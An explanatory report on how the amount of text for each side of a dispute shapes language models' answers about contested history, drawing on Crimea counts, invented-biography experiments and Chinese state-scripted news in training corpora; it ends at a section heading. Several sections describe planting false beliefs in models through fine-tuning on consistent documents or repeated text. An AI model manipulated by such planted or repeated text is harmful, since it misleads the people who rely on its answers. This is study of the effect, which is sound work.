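# How the volume of text shapes what language models believe about contested history

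## How counts of text become a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by processing very large collections of text written by people, and its answers about the past depend heavily on what those collections contain. The two sides of a historical dispute have rarely written, preserved or published equal amounts, so researchers in machine learning and political science have started to measure how much a model's answers favor the side with more text.

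Crimea is a convenient first case because researchers have counted articles from each side's state media. Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, while most governments still regard it as part of Ukraine. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, an open collection of web pages for training language models, for articles from state media. In English they found 215,984 different articles from Russian state-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, a ratio of about 53 to one. The broadcaster RT alone accounts for 105,579 of the Russian articles, and a single agency, Ukrinform, for nearly all of the Ukrainian ones. These totals cover every subject, but Russian outlets also supplied 95 to 99 per cent of the factual statements on most Crimea-related topics. The Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian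 ones write that Russia "annexed" it. Which account would a model trained on both sets give if asked what happened in 2014?

### From pages to probabilities

Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, uses a collection of documents called a corpus. *Common Corpus* (2025) traces the usual approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed web pages, added digitised sources such as books, and trained the model on 300 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

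Training software feeds the model a stretch of text from the corpus. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the penalty would be smaller next time. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so a ministry's press release and a court's findings are processed in the same way.

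A model answers a question by the same process. The question is the start of a text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one. The last two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

In this report, a model "believes" a claim if it asserts that claim, or gives it a higher probability than competing claims, across many wordings of a question. The word implies nothing about inner conviction. Many wordings are needed because single answers are unreliable. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models' positions on Romanian history changed with the question's format and language, and even between identical runs.

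Contested history means past events for which organised parties dispute the facts, causes, responsibility or names. An event can qualify even if the evidence favours one side. Deciding which events qualify takes judgement, and *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), which presents a dataset of "factual" and "revisionist" accounts for testing models, acknowledges that people may contest some of its labels.

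A single event can contain several kinds of dispute. In November 2018 Russian vessels seized three Ukrainian ships near the Kerch Strait, beside Crimea. The number of sailors captured, like the number of dead in a massacre, is a question of fact that records could in principle settle. The two sides' figures in FineWeb, "over 20" and twenty-four, are compatible. Responsibility is harder to settle. Russian articles state that the ships had crossed Russia's maritime border illegally, and Ukrainian articles state that Russian ships fired on them. These statements could both be accurate and people could still disagree about blame. Whether to write that Crimea "rejoined" Russia or was "annexed" is a dispute over names and interpretation. Counting ships or deaths can't resolve it, though counting texts does show which word is more widely used.

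### The simplest account of the vote

Suppose that a certain opening can continue in only two ways, with claim A or with claim B, and that A follows it in a fraction $q$ of the cases in training. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its average penalty is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the penalty is smallest when $p=q$, so the model minimizes the penalty by reproducing the proportions of its training text.

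Those proportions depend on two quantities. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of documents that make each claim, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the number of times the model sees each of those documents. Then

$$P(A)=\frac{w_A n_A}{w_A n_A+w_B n_B}.$$

Under frequency matching, a model gives each claim a probability equal to that claim's share of the text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) uses this rule as a neutral baseline, so two claims that appear equally often each get a probability of 0.5.

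The weights $w$ can differ even if no developer chooses them. FineWeb removes duplicates within each web crawl but keeps pages that recur from one crawl to the next. Li and colleagues found 79 million state-media pages in its English part, but only 21 million distinct ones, so the average article appears almost four times. The non-English companion corpus has 39 million such pages, of which 37 million are distinct, so the average article appears about once.

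In this example, 900 documents support A and 100 support B. The table shows the effect of repeating B's documents more often in training while using each of A's documents once.

| Times each B document is seen | Probability of A | A's share of 1,000 random draws | Answer if the software always takes the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | about 900 | A every time |
| 5 | 64% | about 640 | A every time |
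| 9 | 50% | about 500 | a tie |
| 10 | 47% | about 470 | B every time |

A model that gives claim A a probability of 90 per cent and claim B 10 per cent retains the minority claim, but how often B appears in its answers depends on how the software chooses them. If the software draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, B appears about one time in ten. If it always takes the most likely answer, which engineers call greedy decoding, B never appears, whether A has 51 per cent or 99. Software can also sharpen the probabilities before drawing from them. A "temperature" of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100 per cent, which raises A from 90 per cent to nearly 99, provided a single token decides the answer.

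Greedy decoding also makes the answer change abruptly as $w_B$ rises. A user sees the same answer at every weight from one to eight. The claims tie at nine, and the answer is reversed at ten. In general, the answer switches when the ratio of the weights passes the ratio of the document counts, so the Ukrainian state-media articles would need a weight of about 53 to match the Russian ones.

When documents make more than two competing claims, a model's most likely answer can be one that most of them contradict. Suppose 600 documents about a massacre give six different independent estimates of the death toll, 100 documents for each, and another 150 repeat one official figure. The official figure gets 20 per cent of the probability and each of the others about 13, so it is the most likely answer even though four in five documents contradict it. Krestnikov describes the reverse situation in laboratory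 tests, where errors take many forms and split the probability, so a single correct answer is more likely than any one error without the model having any preference for truth. Death tolls seem especially exposed to this effect because independent researchers rarely arrive at identical numbers, while a government can repeat the same number indefinitely.

The formula's result on a real corpus depends a good deal on which documents one counts. On the state-media articles alone, the Russian side would get about 98 per cent. Ivan Dobrovolsky, a software engineer who argues publicly that AI systems should show Crimea as Ukrainian, used a broader set. He counted all 34.1 million documents that mention Crimea in the English, Ukrainian and Russian parts of C4, an older web corpus from Google, and published the count on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. His classifier, a fixed list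 of 90 textual signals, labelled 891,522 documents as framing Crimea as Russian and 1,271,984 as framing it as Ukrainian. Frequency matching on those numbers gives the Russian framing 41 per cent, and a greedy model would output "Ukraine" every time.

The 41 per cent figure is uncertain. Two annotators confirmed about 94 per cent of a sample of the Russia-framing labels, but they agreed with each other only moderately on the Russian-language pages, and the published check does not cover the Ukraine-framing label. At least 93 per cent of the documents got neither label. The make-up of the Russian side is probably more informative than the total. Over 95 per cent of those documents come from sites with no identified tie to the Russian state. Dobrovolsky's *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian* lists university registers, hotels, bank directories and weather forecasts that place Simferopol in the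 Russian Federation in passing, so text can count towards one side of a dispute even if nobody meant to argue for that side.

Nearly all of the Russia-framing documents are in Russian (881,644, against 3,607 in English). This imbalance casts doubt on the formula's weakest assumption, that both claims follow the same opening. A model computes the probability of a continuation given everything before it, including the language and the style. If A's documents are mostly in one language and B's mostly in another, the wording of the question helps determine which set has more influence on the answer.

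### Evidence that frequency predicts recall

The formula describes an ideal learner. The evidence that counts matter in real models comes mostly from a simpler task, answering trivia questions.

Much of this work follows a 2022 design that Kandpal, Deng and colleagues published in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They used software to identify the people, places and things named in each document across 2.1 terabytes of training text. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, then compared that count with the model's accuracy. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were ten thousand. They used greedy decoding, so these figures measure how often the right answer was the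 model's most likely one.

Human annotators with the background text in front of them did best on the rarest facts, which is evidence against the idea that models miss rare facts because those facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on C4, then deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost the most documents. The second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, so some loss was to be expected anyway, but shorter training would not obviously cause larger losses on those questions.

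Facts that are rare in one collection of web text tend to be rare in others, so switching to a different corpus is unlikely to even things out. Across five separately built corpora, rankings of facts by how often they appear correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the design to 12 languages and to different points in training. They tested saved copies of OLMo-7B, a model whose developers publish its training data, on 1,197 facts in each language. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the end of the period they studied, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the model's probability of recalling it was 0.93. The correlation was already as strong after about 125 billion tokens.

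The correlation of 0.93 describes how the chance of recall rises with frequency, but individual facts are much less predictable. When Liu and colleagues tried to guess from frequency alone whether the model would recall a given fact, the best cut-off was right between 60 and 84 per cent of the time, depending on the language. The cut-offs ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, with 108 in English and 385 in Ukrainian. The model still recalled many facts that fell below their language's cut-off, including 248 in Ukrainian, apparently because it had learned them in English. Such transfer was limited, and worked best where there were few possible answers, as with continents and religions. There is little reason to expect it to carry a whole account of a war from one language to another.

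How a text names things also matters. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia after marking every mention of every person, place and thing, including mentions by pronoun or description. Their best models answered 7.4 per cent of all questions correctly, and 66 per cent of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Joint appearances predicted success better than the subject's popularity or its separate mentions did. The models also forgot some very common facts during training. The common facts they recalled tended to come from passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the frequency of the particular name used in the question, as well as with the frequency of the thing it refers to. If two communities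 call an event by different names, documents that use one name may therefore do less to help a model answer questions that use the other.

Recall depends on a model's size as well as on how often a topic appears, and larger models pick up rarer topics. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that size and topic frequency together explained 60 per cent of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families.

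None of this shows that the side with more text wins an argument. In a trivia test every relevant document supports the same answer, and the only question is whether the model has learned it. Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it contains few contradictions. The counting method could not register a dispute in any case: "Russia annexed Crimea" and "Crimea rejoined Russia" both name Crimea and Russia, so both would add one to the same total. (Even for trivia the count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of their "relevant" documents and found that only a third contained enough to answer the question.)

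Volume could matter in two ways. First, a model needs enough text about a claim to learn it at all, and the recall studies are good evidence for that. Thirty documents describing a village killing may be too few, while both accounts of Crimea have far more text than they need. Second, volume could affect which claim a model outputs once it has learned two that conflict. Learning one claim need not erase the other. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), GPT-2 XL gave two planted, conflicting answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41. Frequency matching is a hypothesis about how a model chooses between such claims, and only experiments with conflicting documents can test it.

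### What else shapes the answer

Most people use models that have been through post-training, in which developers take a pretrained model and show it examples of good replies or reward the replies they prefer. A model that gave A 90 per cent after pretraining may then learn to reply that historians disagree, an answer the formula does not include. The effects of post-training are hard to generalise about. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared how 31 models respond when the text in front of them contradicts what they have memorised, and found that post-training shifted the balance between the two inconsistently across model families.

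Many products also search the web while they answer, which brings in documents that may not be in the training corpus. These documents can apparently change an answer even when most of them take no side. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes a test on the Spratly Islands, which six countries claim. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Vietnam" in English and Vietnamese but "PRC" in Chinese. When the system fetched English documents for the Chinese questions, the Chinese answers also changed to "Vietnam", although most of the documents were neutral.

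*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) found that the language of the question similarly affected GPT-4's answers about Crimea, which were "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. Current models' answers differ less between languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war, including claims to Crimea, in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (wholly pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (wholly pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian, and it was below zero in every language.

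A lead of 53 to one in English-language state media did not determine the models' answers. One likely reason is that state media from all countries make up well under one per cent of FineWeb's English pages, which also include everyone else's writing about the war. Post-training may also have affected the answers. Chupilkin did not trace the answers back to training text, so his results cannot show how much each factor contributed.

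## What a model learns when its documents disagree

To study how conflicting documents affect a model, researchers write contradictory claims themselves, train a model on them, and measure which version it gives the higher probability. Real corpora are harder to learn from because the documents on each side of a dispute differ in number, language, style and date all at once, and few researchers can retrain a large model to vary one of these while keeping the rest fixed.

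*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports the most direct test of frequency. The training text linked a cue to two people, one of whom was the right answer to a later question. The experimenters started each run from the same saved model and changed only how often the cue appeared with each person. When the cue appeared more often with the wrong person, the model shifted towards the wrong answer. So frequency affects which of two learned answers a model gives, as well as whether it can recall a single one.

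Most of the other experiments use biographies of invented people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives three reasons for this. No detail in these biographies follows from any other, so the model can't work out the answer by reasoning. The experimenters control exactly what the text contains. Earlier work also suggests that small models trained on invented biographies store facts in much the same way as large models.

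### One person, two biographies

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a field of study and an employer. They then wrote a second version of each person with all five details changed. In their examples, a newspaper-style text describes Olivia Hamilton as born in Nanjing and educated at Stanford, while a novel-style text that opens with "Once upon a time" describes her as born in Paris in 1803.

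They used GPT-4 to produce 50 templates for each style, and put each version of a person into five templates picked at random. The counts were therefore equal, with five newspaper-style texts for one version and five novel-style texts for the other. They used these texts to fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. (Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller collection.)

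To test the result, they wrote pairs of short, plain statements, one for each version, and compared the probabilities. If $s_A^i$ and $s_B^i$ are the two statements in pair $i$, the preference score is

$$Pr(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[p(s_A^i)>p(s_B^i)\right],$$

which is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives A's version the higher probability. Since both versions appear equally often, a model that only matched frequencies should score about 50. The table shows the scores for the style named first, with the average for the four details other than birth date worked out from the published figures.

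| Comparison | All five details | Birth date | Other four details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers against novels | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Newspapers against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Scientific reports against novels | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Scientific reports against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Newspapers against scientific reports | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
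| Social media against novels | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

The model favoured the formal styles over the informal ones, with almost no difference between the two formal styles or between the two informal ones. Birth dates account for much of this preference, though this seems to depend on the wording of the test. When the test statements were written in the style of a novel, the model still favoured newspapers over novels by a similar average (64.8 per cent), but the largest gap was in fields of study instead of birth dates. This second test also rules out the explanation that the model simply favours whichever version it learned in the style of the question.

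The score counts how often a model gives the newspaper version the higher probability. A model that gave it 51 per cent of the probability in every pair would score 100 per cent, so the 63.9 per cent figure doesn't measure how strongly the model leans. Scores also vary between models. For newspapers against social media, the score was 77.3 per cent in Pythia-6.9B and 57.2 per cent in deepseek-llm-7B, which Li, Cao and colleagues tested in Chinese. Within the Pythia family, the score rose with model size.

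Ministries and news agencies routinely write in formal prose, while witnesses often post on social media or speak to an interviewer. If ordinary training also leads models to favor formal text, official accounts would have a small advantage over testimony even when there are equal numbers of each.

### Credibility by agreement

Li, Cao and colleagues proposed that models lean towards newspapers because details in newspaper-style text match the rest of the pretraining corpus more often than details in novels do, and models learn to use style as a sign of this agreement. To test this idea with sources that had no reputation, they invented two groups of newspaper names, A and B, and began each biography with "According to" and one of the names.

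The invented people were divided into an evidence group and a test group. Each person in the evidence group had one biography from an A newspaper, a conflicting one from a B newspaper, and further biographies with no named source, some repeating A's version and some B's. Each person in the test group had only two biographies, one from A and one from B.

When the unsourced biographies in the evidence group supported A and B equally, the score for the test group was close to 50 per cent. When most of them supported A, the model also favoured A's version of the people in the test group, though no other document supported A's version of them. This preference was stronger when the majority was larger. When nine biographies supported A for every one that supported B, the score rose over about ten passes through the text and then levelled off.

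In one variant, every biography cited "Global News", and the two sources differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000. The model still came to favour the source that agreed with the majority, so the effect did not depend on the model recognising a particular name.

The same treatment also changed the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when the evidence group supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when nine texts supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers.

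This complicates the frequency-matching formula, which treats the number of documents and the weight of each document as separate quantities. Here the weight of a source's document on one subject depended on how many documents agreed with that source on other subjects. If a government supplies most of the text about ten battles, a model could therefore give more weight to its account of an eleventh, even when each side has only one document about that battle. An accurate newspaper will also tend to agree with other texts, and a model that sees only the texts can't tell whether they agree because they are accurate or because they were copied.

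Two teams had found related effects in 2023. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet's account. The share that matched TechNews was that outlet's "reliability". The team then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting accounts.

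When TechNews had matched 75 per cent of the unsourced descriptions, the model gave its account on 92 per cent of new questions. The figure was 100 per cent when TechNews had matched 90 per cent of them, and 98 per cent when it had matched them all. When TechNews had matched half, and neither outlet had the better record, the figure was 60 per cent. The test covered only recall. Berglund and colleagues also tried to get a model to act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions, but the early results were inconclusive.

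*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) replaced the outlets with two random six-character strings, which could have no meaning from pretraining. Each string marked a set of "definitions" that linked nonsense names to famous people such as Cleopatra. In the first stage of training, questions and answers about the names agreed with the definitions marked with one string and contradicted those marked with the other. The second stage contained only new definitions. The model then answered questions about the new names better if their definitions were marked with the string that had been reliable in the first stage. The difference was small, but it held across 20 runs and grew with model size.

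In a variation, the good string sometimes introduced false definitions and the bad string sometimes introduced true ones. When these exceptions were rare, the model absorbed the good string's false definitions more fully than the bad string's true ones. The good string's record elsewhere outweighed answers in the training text that directly contradicted the false definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, on one of their tests, new definitions with a string the model had never seen did better than those with the good string.

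Evidence from a larger model suggests that apparent credibility matters much less when the documents all agree. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, fictional ones, or none at all, and the model learned the claim about equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another helped much more than making them look realistic.

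These findings are compatible. In the invented test group, two documents disagreed and only their sources could distinguish them. In the work by Slocum and colleagues, 40,000 documents agreed, so there was no disagreement for credibility to settle. Credibility probably matters most when the numbers of documents supporting each account are close or both small, which is true of many local killings but few famous battles.

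Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents and found that models typically began to believe false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Implausible claims needed more. Those numbers don't transfer directly to pretraining, because documents about the false claim made up half the text in fine-tuning. For the plausible claims, showing the model a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as showing it a larger set once.

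### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The biographies can't show whether training favours the truth, because nothing about Olivia Hamilton makes Nanjing a truer answer than Paris. Arithmetic can test this, because correct answers follow a rule that a model may be able to learn. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one corpus, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

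With one correct and one wrong solution for every problem, frequency matching gives the correct solution 50 per cent. To check a model against this baseline, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for a problem (12 on average for the random errors). If $c$ is the probability of the correct solution and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are the probabilities of the wrong ones, the correct share is

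$$\frac{c}{c+f_1+f_2+\cdots+f_n}.$$

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0 per cent of the probability when compared with random errors, and 59.4 per cent with a separately built corpus. Compared with the consistent false rule, it received 48.8 per cent. Shorter solutions tend to get more probability whether or not they are correct, but the figure was still only 49.3 per cent when the comparison included only solutions of equal length. Training therefore favoured correct solutions over random errors by about nine points above an even split, but did not favour them over errors that followed a consistent rule.

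On the main corpus, the three smaller models gave the correct solution less than half the probability even against random errors, partly because small models spread probability over solutions that never appeared in training. In later runs with models of up to three billion parameters, the correct solution received about 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and 49 to 51 per cent against errors that followed a consistent rule. The contrast therefore persisted at a larger scale but did not clearly grow.

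Frequency strongly affected whether the model preferred a consistent error. When 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs, and when 80 per cent did, the figure rose to 90 per cent. Random errors had less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct one 20 per cent, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36 per cent.

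Krestnikov first explained models' preference for truth as an effect of compression. A model predicts text well if it can store the text's regularities compactly. A single rule takes little space to store, whether it is true or false, but a model must memorise random errors one by one. On this account, models favour truth over random errors because truth is the more compact system.

The latest version of the paper withdraws its main evidence, which came from corpora with several false rules, one of which the software picked at random for each problem. The model had rated the correct solution above a wrong one 47 per cent of the time with one false rule and 79 per cent with two. This comparison was unfair because, with two rules, the wrong solutions split their half of the probability, so the correct solution is more probable than each wrong one even in a model that only copies frequencies.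 When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the wrong solutions, the correct share was 47.9 per cent with one rule and 47.8 per cent with two.

A follow-up experiment failed for a similar reason. It used a single false rule with a table of constants, and made the rule harder to store by lengthening the table from one constant to 64. The correct share rose from 56 to 72 per cent when measured against the one wrong solution in the corpus, as the compression account predicts, but fell from 56 to 51 per cent when measured against every wrong solution the table could generate. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many wrong entries, so each one gets little. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as something they measured.

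Predictability does appear to matter. In another set of corpora, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared, so a model could learn which error to expect. At 474 million parameters the correct share was 43 per cent, against 55 per cent for random errors. However, the correct solution still beat the expected wrong one when only those two were compared, and the drop could reflect a weaker grasp of arithmetic rather than a move towards the false system. The finding on consistent rules also has an exception. With only one constant in the table, the false rule just described was as consistent as any other, yet the correct solution received 56 per cent against it, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

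One test used ordinary prose instead of arithmetic. It replaced names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and trained models on an equal mix of original and altered text. The models gave the original the higher probability in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs, so they did not favour the true version. State-scripted news, which gives many outlets the same wording, is more like these consistent errors than like scattered rumours.

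### Where the losing version goes

A version that loses in these tests is usually still in the model. *Where Knowledge Collides*, which reported nearly equal probabilities for two planted answers, also traced where in the network the conflict appears. The researchers further trained four models, with one to four billion parameters, on text about 2,000 invented people, half of whom had one contradictory detail each. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on text without the contradictions.

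A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the state after each layer into a provisional prediction. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions kept converging on a single answer, while the other became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

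The experimenters then amplified the 30 attention heads (small components that carry information between positions in the text) that contributed most to the answer the model had not chosen. This switched the answer in 84 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They found no group of heads that settled conflicts in general. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the prompt determines which circuit is more active, but they describe this as inconclusive. It would fit the finding that the language of a question can change the answer about Crimea.

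The researchers also repeated the experiment with real people and events from *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a dataset of facts that stay fixed, change over time or depend on a point of view. The same intervention switched only 48 to 78 per cent of those answers. The researchers had not controlled how these real subjects appeared in the original pretraining text, and fewer attention heads supported just one of the two answers.

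### Conflicts in the prompt

Documents can also conflict in the prompt, the text that a user or search tool gives the model when it answers. These documents affect only that exchange and do not change the model's parameters. Repetition can influence answers either during training or through the prompt, and the remedies differ.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or organisation. They recorded the probability of each answer without sources, then added a source to each table and measured the change. Government agencies had the strongest effect, followed by newspapers, and then by private individuals and social media users. In 11 of the 13 models, both kinds of institution had a stronger effect than both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social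 media accounts with more followers also had a stronger effect.

They then gave the models a table from a government agency and a conflicting one from a social media user, and showed the social media table twice. All 13 models now leaned towards the social media version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users produced a shift of 34 points. When a single table named both users in its heading, the shift was only six points and the models still leaned towards the government version. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people it was attributed to. A historian would do roughly the reverse, and would not count a second copy from the same witness as new evidence.

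Instructing the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Combining extra training with an instruction about credibility worked better. In one small model, it cut the effect of repetition by 79 per cent when a table from a government source contradicted an unsourced one. The models also rarely declined to answer. Even when "Can't be answered" was an option and each table had a source, nine of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 13 per cent.

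The order of sources in a prompt can matter too. When sources disagreed in *The SMeL Test* (2025), Llama models leaned strongly towards the first source, and GPT-4o often leaned towards the last. No model tested consistently followed the trustworthy source. The size of these effects in current products is uncertain, because newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, and Schuster and colleagues did not let their models reason step by step.

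What a model learned in training limits how much a prompt can change its answers. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 models and found that when a prompt contradicted a memorised answer, models tended to give the memorised answer more often if they were larger or the subject was mentioned more frequently, though model families differed considerably. A search result may therefore change an answer about an obscure massacre more easily than one about a famous war. Claims from a prompt also last less well under challenge than claims learned in training. Slocum and colleagues found that models used false claims from a prompt in related tasks, but often abandoned them when another model argued back. Models trained on documents that made the same claims mostly kept to them, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge.

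### From invented lives to real events

Some of these results apply to history more than others. The results from the swapped encyclopedia and the consistent false rules are good evidence that learning to predict text need not, by itself, favour a true account over an equally common and equally orderly false one. This evidence covers only one stage of training, and Krestnikov explicitly makes no claims about commercial models. Later training, web search and step-by-step reasoning could all change which account a model favours.

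The evidence for credibility by agreement is more mixed. Li, Cao and colleagues showed it only in fine-tuning, where a small model went through clean, artificial text several times, and they warn that it may not hold for real data. But the model already favoured newspaper style before they intervened, so ordinary pretraining can evidently teach a model to treat some kinds of text differently. In a related test, the model learned to group the invented newspapers by their record when the name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. A model predicts from left to right, so a name at the end can't affect how it predicts the claim before it. Real news reports often name the source after the claim, as in "the ministry said", which may make it harder for a model to learn which sources are credible.

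Invented people also have no connections to anything else the model knows, whereas a false account of a real war may conflict with what it knows about geography, dates and the people involved. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the probability that the model gave a false claim before training was a good predictor of whether training would instil it. A claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law proved fragile under scrutiny, while plausible inventions about recent events held up. Presumably, denial of a world war would also be fragile, while a false account of who fired first in a village would hold up. If so, the invented biographies are a better guide to little-known events than to famous ones.

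The arithmetic experiments are the weakest analogy for contested history. A model that learns to multiply can solve a problem it has never seen, but no rule gives the number of people who died in a particular village. The correct solution in Krestnikov's corpora was also always a single string, and only the errors ever varied. In a historical dispute, the false account may be the consistent one, as when a ministry repeats one death toll while independent estimates differ. None of these experiments set one consistent falsehood against many accounts that were each roughly right.

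## Chinese state-scripted news in training data and chatbots

The Chinese government writes some news articles and directs newspapers to print them, so dozens of papers may carry the same text on one day. These articles are a real-world counterpart to the consistent errors in Krestnikov's arithmetic experiments, although a scripted article may be accurate. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced such text from web pages into training data, and then into the answers of ChatGPT and Claude, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026).

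Waight and colleagues define state-coordinated media as news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. The ideal experiment would be to train a commercial model twice, with and without this text, and compare the answers. Outsiders can't do that, so the researchers ran six smaller studies. They concede that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

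### Scripted articles on unrelated websites

In Study 1, Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, a public training corpus of web pages in 167 languages. About 189 million of its documents are in Chinese. Their samples of state text were 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and shows users approved news.

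Web pages rarely reproduce an article exactly, because they also contain menus, advertisements and other stories. The team therefore measured overlap in sequences of five words. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers of times that sequence $i$ appears in two documents, their similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

The cut-off for a match was a similarity of 0.2, which is the score for an article and a web page that each contain 500 different sequences and share 100 of them. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs by eye. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one thought that 86 per cent involved copying and the other thought that 95 per cent did.

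About 3.1 million (1.64 per cent) of the Chinese documents matched. Pages about football and the weather matched at roughly that rate. The rate for pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword.

Waight and colleagues compared the total with Wikipedia, a standard source of training data. Documents matching state-scripted news outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to one. This comparison is uneven because it counts copies of scripted articles on other sites but not copies of Wikipedia articles. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to one.

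| Part of CulturaX's Chinese documents | How the team counted it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State-coordinated articles | Shared text | 1.64% |
| Chinese Wikipedia articles | Shared text | 0.13% |
| Chinese government and court websites | Web address | 1.65% |
| Chinese Wikipedia's website | Web address | 0.04% |

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from sites that the team could identify as Chinese government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and an online fiction provider. Dobrovolsky found a similar pattern among pages that frame Crimea as Russian. Blocking every official outlet would therefore remove only a small part of the state's wording.

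A match may amount to only a few paragraphs, so 1.64 per cent is the share of documents that contain some state text. When the research assistants compared the subjects of the paired documents, they most often found no central subject, usually because the web page combined several unrelated texts. Some of the overlap is stock political phrasing that spreads without any official order. A page could also quote a scripted article to criticise it. However, the two samples cover only a small part of what the state publishes. When the team repeated the search with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the largest state news agency, and transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, match rates were higher for every keyword.

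Study 1 counts pages with state text, but nobody counted the pages that contradict them, and the frequency-matching formula needs both numbers. Even for the keyword with the highest rate, where almost a quarter of pages match state text, the count doesn't show which account is more common.

### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

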